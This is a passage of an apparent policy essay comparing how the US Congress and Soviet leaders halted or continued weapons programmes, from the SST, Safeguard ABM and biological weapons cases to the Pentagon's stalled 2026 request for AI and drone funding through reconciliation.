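How weapons programmes begin matters for oversight, because a legislature cannot refuse a weapon it has never heard of. Evangelista (1989), in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, compared how the United States and the Soviet Union developed tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In the United States the push came "from the bottom". Researchers in company or government laboratories proposed a weapon and won over colleagues and military officers. Together they promoted it until enough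 people had a stake in it, then waited for a favourable moment to get approval from the top. A Cornell thesis on the same cases, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, adds that American advocates pointed to a foreign threat late in the process, to justify a weapon that already had strong support.

The push for new Soviet weapons came "from the top". Secrecy isolated researchers from one another, which made it hard for a new idea to gather support. Soviet leaders usually acted after an American advance alarmed them, but they could then act on a huge scale. *How technology fuels the arms race*, a 1988 article in Technology Review, describes the Soviet system as poor at inventing weapons but good at concentrating resources and mass-producing them.

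If Evangelista is right, the two systems need to restrain weapons projects at different stages. Congress has its best chance early, when a project is cheap and few jobs depend on it, but that is also when legislators are least likely to notice it. In the Soviet Union, a few leaders could stop a programme at any stage if someone told them the truth about it. The Cornell thesis suggests a bargain based on this difference, in which the United States would limit new technology and the Soviet Union would limit numbers.

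The contrast is useful but oversimplified. Soviet institutes could request money for long-term research, so their scientists could take some initiative. The airliner also runs counter to the American pattern, because President Kennedy committed the government to it in 1963, after Britain and France had agreed to build theirs.

### The airliner that Congress stopped

Boeing designed the American supersonic transport, or SST, to carry about 300 passengers at 1,800 miles an hour. The government paid for most of its development. Congress had appropriated about $708 million for fiscal 1962 to 1970, according to a radio discussion archived by MITH, a digital humanities institute at the University of Maryland. By March 1971 the investment had reached about $864 million, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*. Nixon had asked for another $290 million to develop two prototypes, according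 to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*.

By then the aircraft had become a national political issue. Costs had risen sharply, and environmental groups warned of noise on the ground and damage to the ozone layer. The House narrowly approved the money in May 1970, but the Senate cut all of it in December. The two chambers compromised by funding the project only until the end of March 1971 and holding a separate vote on whether to continue, so members could no longer support the SST merely by passing a large transport bill. A new House rule also made each member's votes on amendments public.

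NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reports that the House first rejected the money 218 to 204, then confirmed its decision in a roll call vote. League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives the first count as 217 to 204. The later results come from the congressional voting database Voteview, including its *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*.

| Date in 1971 | Chamber | Question | Result |
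|---|---|---|---|
| March 18 | House | Remove $134 million for two prototypes | Passed, 215–204 on the roll call |
| March 24 | Senate | Restore the $134 million | Failed, 46–51 |
| May 12 | House | Continue the programme after all | Passed, 201–195 |
| May 19 | Senate | Remove $85.3 million for development | Passed, 58–37 |
| July 29 | House | Agree to the Senate's terms on money to close the programme | Passed, 307–99 |

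Nixon telephoned wavering senators before the March vote and still lost. In May the House changed its mind, and a handful of members nearly brought the aircraft back, which shows how fragile a refusal can be. But Time reported that by then Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, broken up its design team and closed the Seattle factory where it was building the prototype. Two months without public money had made the programme much harder to restart.

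The cancellation of the supersonic transport (SST) is the clearest success for Congress's power of the purse in the three races. Congress could stop the SST by withholding money because Boeing, unlike the largest AI developers, would not fund its own project.

Democracies do not always hold back from expensive projects, as Concorde shows. Britain and France agreed to build it in 1962, expecting to spend roughly £150–170 million, but development eventually cost more than £1 billion. Harold Wilson's newly elected government thought the project a waste of money and wanted to withdraw in 1964. Britain stayed in because the agreement had no cancellation clause and France might have sued.

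Britain and France did build a working aircraft, Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It failed commercially, as only the two countries' national airlines bought it and just fourteen entered commercial service. The United States, having declined to build its own supersonic airliner, had hurt Concorde's prospects in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flights over land.

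The Soviet Tu-144 was the first supersonic airliner to fly, on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. Brezhnev's government needed no public vote to pay for it, and there is no reliable figure for its total cost. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. Aeroflot, the state airline, began regular passenger service in November 1977 and ended it seven months later, after 55 flights. Britain and France kept Concorde in passenger service for another 25 years.

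The United States stopped in 1971, Britain and France carried on for decades, and the Soviet Union built its aircraft but soon stopped using it for passengers, so whether a country was a democracy does not explain the outcome. A better explanation is whether a body separate from the executive could veto the project. Congress could defeat a president who wanted to continue, whereas British and French governments normally controlled a majority in parliament and had bound themselves to each other by treaty. Presidential democracies may spend more on defence in general, but in this case the United States, the presidential democracy, ended its programme.

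The United States also lost little by leaving the race. Its manufacturers continued to dominate the market for ordinary jets, while its rivals paid for a prestigious aircraft that hardly anyone wanted to buy. Legislators couldn't be sure of that in 1971, so their vote supports the narrower claim that a rival's progress is poor evidence that a technology is worth having.

### A missile defence both sides had reason to limit

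Missile defence was a more serious contest, because each side feared for its survival. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to track incoming nuclear missiles and fires interceptors to destroy them. The main systems of the time destroyed missiles with nuclear explosions. The early Soviet start fits badly with Evangelista's account of leaders reacting to the Americans. Seven marshals wrote to the Central Committee in August 1953 to ask for work on a missile defence, according to Military Review's *On March 4, 1961, the first anti-missile defense system*, a popular history.

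*Pravda told the truth* (Tigay, 2012) quotes the historian Victor Gobarev, who concluded that lobbying by the marshals, support from the military-industrial complex and finally a majority of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, "carried the day for missile defense". In March 1961 a Soviet interceptor destroyed a missile in a test over Kazakhstan. According to Air Power Australia, a specialist website, the Central Committee had already ordered a system for Moscow, the A-35, with 32 launch sites planned around the city.

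Soviet newspapers did not give the public an independent way to judge any of this. Tigay compared the coverage in *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* during the arms talks of 1969 to 1972 with what Soviet diplomats told the Americans in private. The papers repeated the diplomats' themes, reported dissent in the United States and softened their tone when negotiations went well. Soviet readers could learn that American senators opposed an ABM system, but they had no similar Soviet debate to follow.

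Even within the Soviet government, information about the country's forces was scarce. Savel'yev and Detinov, who both took part in Soviet arms control decisions, describe a Politburo commission known as the Big Five that supervised the arms limitation talks from 1969, with a working group of officials beneath it. Some Soviet negotiators apparently knew less about their own country's forces than the Americans did. In *Cold Dawn* (1973), the journalist John Newhouse reported that a Soviet general at the talks, Nikolai Ogarkov, asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians.

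#### The tied vote

Nixon announced his own system, Safeguard, in early 1969. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, describes a plan for twelve sites to stop an accidental launch or a small Chinese attack and to protect some American missile fields. Nixon first asked for money for two sites, Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana.

Unlike the Soviet decision, the American decision to deploy Safeguard went through months of public argument. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment by only 10 votes to 7. Opponents on the committee planned to publish a minority report, the first against a major defence system that most commentators could remember, according to a Canadian embassy dispatch in University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*. Critics said that Safeguard would not work, would cost several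 times the Pentagon's estimate and would damage the chances of an agreement with Moscow. Supporters cited the multiple-warhead missiles they expected the Soviet Union to have soon.

Three amendments came to a vote on August 6, 1969, and the details matter because popular accounts often reduce them to one tie:

- Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, moved to bar all money for Safeguard, including research. The Senate rejected this by 89 to 11.
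- She then offered a version that still barred all work on Safeguard but allowed research on other missile defences. The vote was 50–50.
- Senators John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart wanted to permit research but forbid deployment. Their amendment failed by 49 to 51.

According to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*, the second vote came about because Cooper and Hart's supporters expected to lose narrowly without Smith, who refused to vote any money for Safeguard. They persuaded her to propose a text they could all support. The Senate split 50–50 on it, and an amendment needs a majority to pass. Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it, making the result 50–51. In Burr's account, only Agnew's vote saved Safeguard, but the tie was already enough to defeat the amendment.

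Opponents lost again in August 1970, when the Senate voted 52 to 47 against removing $322.2 million for additional sites, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483*. The votes still restrained the program, because the White House learned from such small margins that the full twelve-site system was probably out of reach. Burr concludes that Congress never fully funded the system, and that weak congressional support made the State Department's and Moscow's arguments for limits harder to resist.

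#### How the treaty came about

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, hoped to trade limits on Safeguard for limits on Soviet offensive missiles, so they needed Congress to keep paying for a system they might give up. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each country defend only its capital. Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites.

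The Soviet delegation liked the offer. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird then warned that a leak could seriously affect the debate in Congress, because legislators would be even less willing to fund a large system if they knew Moscow would accept a tiny one. The administration was asking Congress for money while hoping it would not learn a fact directly relevant to the request. The Soviet position eventually leaked, so the open American system did inform its legislature, but partly through a breach of confidence that the executive had tried to prevent.

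Soviet leaders had their own reasons to settle. CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had substantially reduced its plans for Moscow's missile defence, probably because it recognised that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. Military and technical limits restrained an authoritarian government too, once its leaders accepted them, without a legislature having to refuse the money.

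In May 1971, after a year and a half of talks, the two governments agreed to work towards a permanent treaty on missile defence, together with some limits on offensive weapons (Nazarkin, 2021). The following month, the Soviet Council of Ministers authorised the A-135, an improved system for Moscow, according to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, a private website and a weak source for the date. If the date is right, the Soviet government was planning its next system while negotiating a limit, although the treaty would allow that system if it stayed small.

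Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It banned missile defence of a country's whole territory but allowed each side two defence sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of missiles. Kissinger told Congress that limiting defences would reduce the reason to build more offensive missiles, since neither side would need extra warheads to get past a large shield. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. One moral argument against it was that the United States would be giving up an available means of protecting its population.

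Congress then went further than the treaty required. It refused to pay for a site at Washington, and in 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. The Americans kept Grand Forks. The Army declared that site fully operational on October 1, 1975, and the House voted the next day to close it. The Senate agreed in November, and the Army began shutting it down early in 1976. The system had cost nearly $6 billion. The closure shows that Congress could stop even a finished project, but it did so only after most of the money had been spent.

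#### What Moscow kept

The Soviet Union kept its site. A secret 1985 memo, published and translated in Podvig's *Very modest expectations* (2012), shows how little protection it expected from the site. The version then in service could intercept a single long-range missile coming from some directions. The next one, the A-135, was supposed to stop one or two modern long-range missiles, plus up to 35 of the shorter-range Pershing 2s based in West Germany. In 1987 the Soviet Ministry of Defence found the A-135 unsatisfactory in tests and sent it back to the designers. It entered full service only in 1995, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

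The two regimes seem to differ on missile defence. Both had spent heavily on systems that a large attack could defeat, but Congress closed the American site at Grand Forks within months, while the Soviet project continued for decades. The Soviet Ministry of Defence could reject a faulty version, but no elected body could ask whether the country needed a better one. However, the treaty permitted a site at Moscow, and protecting the capital may have mattered more to Soviet leaders than protecting Grand Forks did to Congress.

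The Soviet Union mostly complied with the treaty. According to the 1985 memo, Soviet development respected it except for two projects to protect particular targets, which would have broken the treaty if deployed. Neither appears to have been deployed. The Soviet Union did break the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar was the size of a large building, which made it hard for even a closed government to hide, and American satellites found it in 1983. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

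The treaty limited only defences. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let each side put more warheads on its missiles, and the American stock of strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew from it without a vote in Congress, although approving it had required a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

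Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that an international network of scientists and other supporters of disarmament had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence during the 1980s. After 1989 the Soviet system opened up and the network's members could campaign more freely, but they became less effective. Under the centralised government, outside advice could lead to restraint if a few well-placed people won over a leader who was willing to listen. In the more open system, they faced more competition, and leaders had less power to carry out what they had agreed to.

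### Giving up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, less than four months after the Safeguard votes, Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. In a statement submitted to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated". The government destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories and laboratories to other uses.

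Nixon renounced biological weapons on his executive authority, without a vote in Congress. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes a review that the White House ordered in the spring of 1969. Officials doubted that the weapons would be much use in war, since they were unpredictable and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon if the United States developed it. The United States would lose little by renouncing it, and doing so might discourage others.

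Nixon imposed this restraint by order, which people usually consider an authoritarian strength. Legislators did not make the decision, but public scrutiny helped bring the subject to his attention. An Army nerve agent test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968, and members of Congress had begun to question both chemical and biological programmes in public.

The CIA secretly kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin that Nixon's order required it to destroy. A Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed this in public hearings in 1975. The case shows that a president's order did not guarantee obedience and that an independent investigation could find a breach within a few years.

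#### A convention without inspectors

Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and came into force in March 1975. It banned countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring the weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory.

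At the end of 1971, just before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The work, which had begun in 1928, now moved into genetic engineering. Many of its scientific aims had appeared in the American programme before 1969, so Soviet planners were partly copying work that the United States had already stopped. This fits Evangelista's observation that Soviet weapons followed American ones, but not the usual idea of a race, because the American halt did not slow the Soviet programme.

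Leitenberg and Zilinskas tell this history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), based on interviews with Soviet scientists, Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents. The expansion relied on Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian employer but managed a top secret project called Ferment. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At its height the whole programme was far larger than the American one it copied. A review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* puts the number of people involved at 65,000.

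The Soviet Union kept at least seven or eight factories ready to produce biological weapons before a major war. Leitenberg estimates that together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested thirteen agents and the means to deliver them. But the known delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China, and American restraint left allies more exposed than the United States itself.

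Very few people could object to the programme. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that oversaw military industry. Most of the people who knew enough to recommend closing it had careers that depended on keeping it open. A leader could in theory halt it with one order, but he relied on these same people to tell him what existed.

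#### Did American deception encourage the Soviets?

The United States may have made the problem worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, while his government was publicly trying to persuade Moscow that it had ended its biological programme, they kept sending messages through a double agent, now claiming that the United States had secretly kept the programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

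The effect of the deception is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that it may have led to a large expansion of Soviet anthrax work. In his 2014 statement, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if Soviet leaders had already decided to cheat and the messages influenced only how much anthrax they wanted. The Central Committee papers Leitenberg had seen never mention the messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

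The affair weakens the idea that open countries can easily prove their restraint. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme, because none existed, but the lack of evidence may not have convinced anyone in Moscow. A democracy can publicly announce a policy and still damage its credibility through agencies that few elected officials are watching.

#### How the programme came to light

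The first strong public evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to inspect the site, so it could not confirm them, and the programme continued for another decade.

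In October 1989, seventeen years after the signing of the convention, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. American and British leaders and diplomats then raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They kept the pressure largely private, so voters in both democracies had little chance to judge their governments' response to the broken treaty.

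Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Politburo documents show that officials had begun discussing it in 1986, when they proposed destroying the stockpiles and keeping everything else. Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo. Gorbachev was also losing control of the Soviet Union and needed support from hardliners. This suggests that authoritarian rulers cannot always halt a programme easily, because they may lack the facts or the political strength to do so.

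Boris Yeltsin, elected president of Russia in 1991, did little better. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted in early 1992 that the programme had existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers responsible, but they kept their jobs. After further defections, the United States and Britain got Russia to promise in September 1992 to open the Defence Ministry's biological facilities to visits, but Russian negotiators let the talks drag on until they ended in 1996.

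American and European money for converting facilities achieved more than these promises. It gave foreigners access to the former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites, where they could confirm that the work had become civilian. The three main Defence Ministry laboratories accepted no such help and were still closed to outsiders in 2014, when Leitenberg wrote that nobody could tell whether they had stopped weapons work.

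## Congress and the Pentagon's AI money

Congress ended the supersonic airliner and the Safeguard missile defence by refusing to pay for them. In 2003 it did the same to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to find terrorists by searching records of ordinary life. This is the closest precedent for Congress stopping a military AI programme, although parts of the work survived in another agency. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for a much larger sum for AI and wanted Congress to provide it through reconciliation, outside the annual appropriation bills. Congress had not done so by late November 2026, but this was not a refusal of the kind that ended Total Information Awareness.

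### The programme Congress closed in 2003

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's most experimental research, set up an Information Awareness Office in early 2002 under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan. The September 11 hijackers had left traces in travel, banking and immigration records that nobody had put together in time. Poindexter wanted software that could search many databases at once, link each person's records and pick out patterns resembling preparations for an attack.

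The government would have to search the records of a great many innocent people to find a few suspects this way. In November 2002 the *New York Times* columnist William Safire warned of computer dossiers on 300 million Americans. DARPA replied that it was only developing tools and was testing them on invented or lawfully obtained data. That description of the research was fair, but it left open who would use the finished tools and on whom.

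In February 2003 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden that gave the administration ninety days to explain the programme or lose its funding. The amendment also barred agencies from using the system on Americans unless Congress specifically authorized it. The Pentagon delivered its explanation in May, which kept the funding in place, and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. In July, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan publicised another of the office's projects, a market where traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. The Pentagon cancelled the market almost immediately, and Poindexter resigned in August.

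Congress refused the money in section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for fiscal 2004, which President George W. Bush signed on September 30, 2003. The section barred the programme from receiving any funds "appropriated or otherwise made available in this or any other Act", so the Pentagon could not continue the work with money from a different law. Congress defined the programme to include both of its names, any successor in any federal department and the individual components that DARPA had developed. In the accompanying report, legislators told the Pentagon to close Poindexter's office immediately but let four of its less controversial projects continue.

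The same section exempted from the ban "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which Congress described in a classified annex and paid for through the intelligence budget. Agencies could use these tools only for lawful military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

In *TIA Lives On*, a 2006 National Journal article, the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of TIA's most important components had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a research group at the headquarters of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. The prototype that tied the separate tools together became "Basketball", and a project to help analysts anticipate attacks became "Topsail". When Wyden asked intelligence chiefs about such transfers at a public hearing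 that February, General Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, would answer only in closed session.

Given the exception, the transfer was probably legal. Congress had stopped DARPA from building the combined system and had restricted how agencies could use what was left. But the public could not read the annex, and legislators who had read it could not discuss it openly, so it was hard to check whether the agencies respected those limits. Harris adds in *The Watchers* (2010) that the privacy research Poindexter had funded alongside the search tools did not survive, so the refusal may have left the remaining work with fewer privacy safeguards.

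### What the Pentagon asked for in 2026

The 2027 defence request totals $1.45 trillion, 44% more than Congress enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). About $1.1 trillion of it is discretionary, which means it depends on the annual appropriation bill. The other $350 billion is mandatory and would come from a separate law, which the Pentagon proposed passing as a reconciliation bill. That $350 billion includes $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's secondary name for the Defense Department.

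| Request through reconciliation | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Government-owned computing centres in the United States and abroad, some capacity owned and run by contractors, and portable computing units for forces in the field |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Unspecified "disruptive capabilities"; the details are classified |
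| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, and the logistics, software and staff to operate drones in large numbers |

The overview justifies the $46 billion in a single paragraph. The Pentagon now buys clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, separately as needs arise. Officials call this inefficient and financially unsustainable, and argue that shared infrastructure would avoid duplication and let the government bargain as one large buyer. Some of the regional centres would support a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon may want to train large models itself as well as run models built by companies.

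The $46 billion request is far larger than any civilian AI programme in the federal budget, but it is only about as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital projects every twenty days in the third quarter of 2026. Congress can decide whether the military owns a large supply of AI computing power, but refusing this money would do little to slow the companies developing the most advanced AI.

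The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which leads the Pentagon's effort to field large numbers of uncrewed systems that can work together. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group and put $53.6 billion of it, or 98%, in the reconciliation package. That left about $1 billion in the regular budget for appropriators to review as usual.

Much of this is not strictly AI spending. The largest share, $16.9 billion, would buy uncrewed systems and signal future demand to manufacturers. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against other countries' drones, and $13.5 billion to a supply network of leased sites and container platforms. The software that lets autonomous systems cooperate would get $4.5 billion. Counting the whole $102.5 billion as the Pentagon's "AI budget" would therefore considerably overstate its AI spending.

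A smaller item in the package would have weakened Congress's annual control over spending more permanently. The Pentagon asked for $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in areas including AI hardware and quantum computing. After 2027 the fund would finance itself from its returns and asset sales. The Pentagon did not intend to ask for more appropriations, so Congress would have had only one chance to refuse the money.

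### Why officials wanted the other route

In April, Jules Hurst gave reporters another reason for the mandatory request besides flexibility over timing, saying that it was for one-time increases. That makes some sense for computing centres, since a government doesn't build the same data centre every year. It is less convincing for equipping and running them, because AI chips age quickly, and electricity and staff cost money every year. The drone request also includes $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises, integration and upkeep, which a drone force will continue to need.

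A separate package was probably also attractive because the $46 billion for computing can be added to spending on ships, aircraft and soldiers' pay, instead of competing with them under the annual bill's limited total, and because the Senate can pass it without any votes from the minority party.

That would have changed when and how Congress reviewed the money. Managers of a programme in the annual bill have to justify its funding every year, and they know that a bad year can lose them the next year's funding. Congress made the defence money in its 2025 reconciliation law, about $152 billion, available until September 2029. If the AI money had come on similar terms, officials would have had less need to return each spring to defend it. The Pentagon's overview presents this kind of security as an advantage for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States, stating that $17.1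 billion would "create irreversible momentum".

The Golden Dome missile shield had received about $23 billion through the 2025 law. In January 2026 Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the House and Senate defence appropriators had complained of getting too little budget detail to assess that money or oversee the projects planned for the year. The AI request was for a computing network, but it would have been funded the same way and could have caused the same problem, and one part of it was classified from the start.

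Funding programmes through reconciliation also had drawbacks for the Pentagon. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee notes that a continuing resolution extends annual appropriations but not programmes funded this way. It also found that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money to contracts or other obligations, which the committee treats as a failure. Hurst could answer that reconciliation was meant to let the Pentagon choose when to commit money, but the slow pace fits poorly with the claim that the needs were urgent.

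### How the package stalled

Republicans on the appropriations committees were among the first to object. At a hearing in April 2026, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or a supplemental request. In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that Senate appropriators were making another defence reconciliation bill less likely. The House Appropriations Committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. It wanted recurring purchases funded through annual appropriations rather than a separate process with its own timetable and committees.

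These members were also defending their own power against the armed services committees. That doesn't make their objection wrong, because bypassing the appropriators usually means skipping the closest review of the request.

Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026), which summarises reporting by Breaking Defense. This was the clearest sign that the package was in trouble, because Rogers stood to gain power from it: his committee would have written much of the House's defence text. If a smaller bill was still possible, he wanted it to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. He put other needs ahead of computing power,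 but did not say that the Pentagon should have less of it.

Senator Chris Coons had already said that Congress was out of time for reconciliation, and Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that he expected the final defence total to be closer to $1 trillion. From January, Democrats will control both chambers and Republicans will no longer be able to pass a party-line package, so the November election may do more to stop the AI request than any vote on AI.

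#### What the Senate moved, and what it left

On November 16 the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own defence bill. It took nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time mandatory money and put it into the regular budget. If the $46 billion for computing was part of that, it would have had a realistic chance of becoming law.

Most of it cannot have been. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the bill, the largest transfers are multiyear munitions contracts at $40.6 billion, Golden Dome at $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter at $5.7 billion. The sum is simple:

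$69 billion − ($40.6 billion + $9.4 billion + $5.7 billion) = $13.3 billion

Even if the committee had spent everything left over on AI computing, it would have covered less than a third of the request. The most it could have spent was probably lower, about $10 billion, because the summary also describes an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group as a way to build drone work into the base budget. A smaller sum for computing could still fit, but at least $32 billion of the Pentagon's request still depended on reconciliation or a later bill.

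The committee's explanatory statement recommends almost $92 billion above the discretionary request for critical areas. Its examples include munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding, but not AI computing. Yet the bill's overall total is about $25 million below the request, so the committee had to take slightly more from other accounts than it added. It cut shipbuilding and research to make room, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. Reconciliation had let the Pentagon avoid these trade-offs. Adding another $46 billion for computing without raising the regular total would have required further cuts of the same size.

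Drones fared better than computing, but the sums are still small compared with the request. The Senate committee's extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group is less than 6% of what the Pentagon sought for it through reconciliation. The House version provides $1 billion, according to *House Appropriations Committee releases FY27 defense spending bill* by Traders Union, a financial website that is not a strong source for defence budgets, but the figure matches the part of the request that the Pentagon left in the regular budget.

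Neither bill is law. The House committee approved its version 34 to 27 in June, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when or whether members would meet to debate theirs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The government was running on a continuing resolution, which normally bars agencies from starting new programmes.

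Congress therefore treated the AI request differently from the programme it targeted in 2003, when it forbade spending on that programme by name and tried to prevent successors. In 2026 appropriators objected to the way the Pentagon wanted to pay for its priorities, then funded some of them through regular appropriations. No reconciliation package came to a vote, so no legislator had to say whether the military should own $46 billion worth of AI infrastructure. The Pentagon can ask again in its 2028 budget without having to overturn an earlier decision. A delay can still matter in a fast-changing field, but this one does not mean Congress judged that the Pentagon was moving too fast on AI.

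The regular route lets appropriators impose that sort of judgment. In the same November bill, the Senate committee restricted contracts awarded without competition, after the Space Force had given SpaceX alone large awards in two satellite programmes. The committee wants the additional money for those programmes to support several suppliers. Legislators could attach similar terms to AI computing, for example by limiting who may run the centres or requiring tests before a model goes onto a classified network. They have fewer chances to do this when a request bypasses their bill.

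### Rules on use, and accounts that fail audits

Congress can also set conditions in the annual defense authorization bill. For 2027, the House Armed Services Committee published a subcommittee draft with two AI provisions. Section 1501 concerns a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, so that officials could learn from failures in systems already in use. Section 1512 concerns a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. These aims differ but are compatible, since a military that adopts models quickly has more need to record what goes wrong. Judging by their titles, neither section would ban any military use of AI.

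The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the authorization bill to the full Senate in June, and the House passed its own amended bill on July 22. By mid-November, legislators had not yet agreed on a final text, so even these modest provisions were only proposals.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has mostly asked for information. The authorization act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within thirty days, and the act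 for 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves or deploys. Legislators who object to a change or a weapon would still have to pass a law or cut funding to stop it.

The House appropriations bill would also slightly reduce Congress's control over Pentagon spending. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, it allows Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to cut $1 billion from across the department without consulting Congress, on the assumption, which they call false, that AI tools will produce savings. Even if the savings appear, the secretary would decide which programmes lose money, a decision appropriators usually make.

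Legislators tracking the spending also have to rely on poor accounts. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its ninth annual audit, and it has not passed one since department-wide audits began in 2018. Hurst told reporters that the most important development was a change in audit strategy, and the department says it can still reach clean accounts in 2028, the deadline Congress set in law. In earlier years the auditors could not get enough evidence to confirm the accounts, which does not mean they found theft.

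The Pentagon says it has been buying AI computing clusters piecemeal. A committee that wants to know how much computing power the military already owns before paying for $46 billion more may have to rely on records that auditors can't verify. Failing audits has had little effect on the Pentagon's funding so far. Congress provided about $1 trillion for 2026 after eight failures in a row.

### When a supplier set the limits

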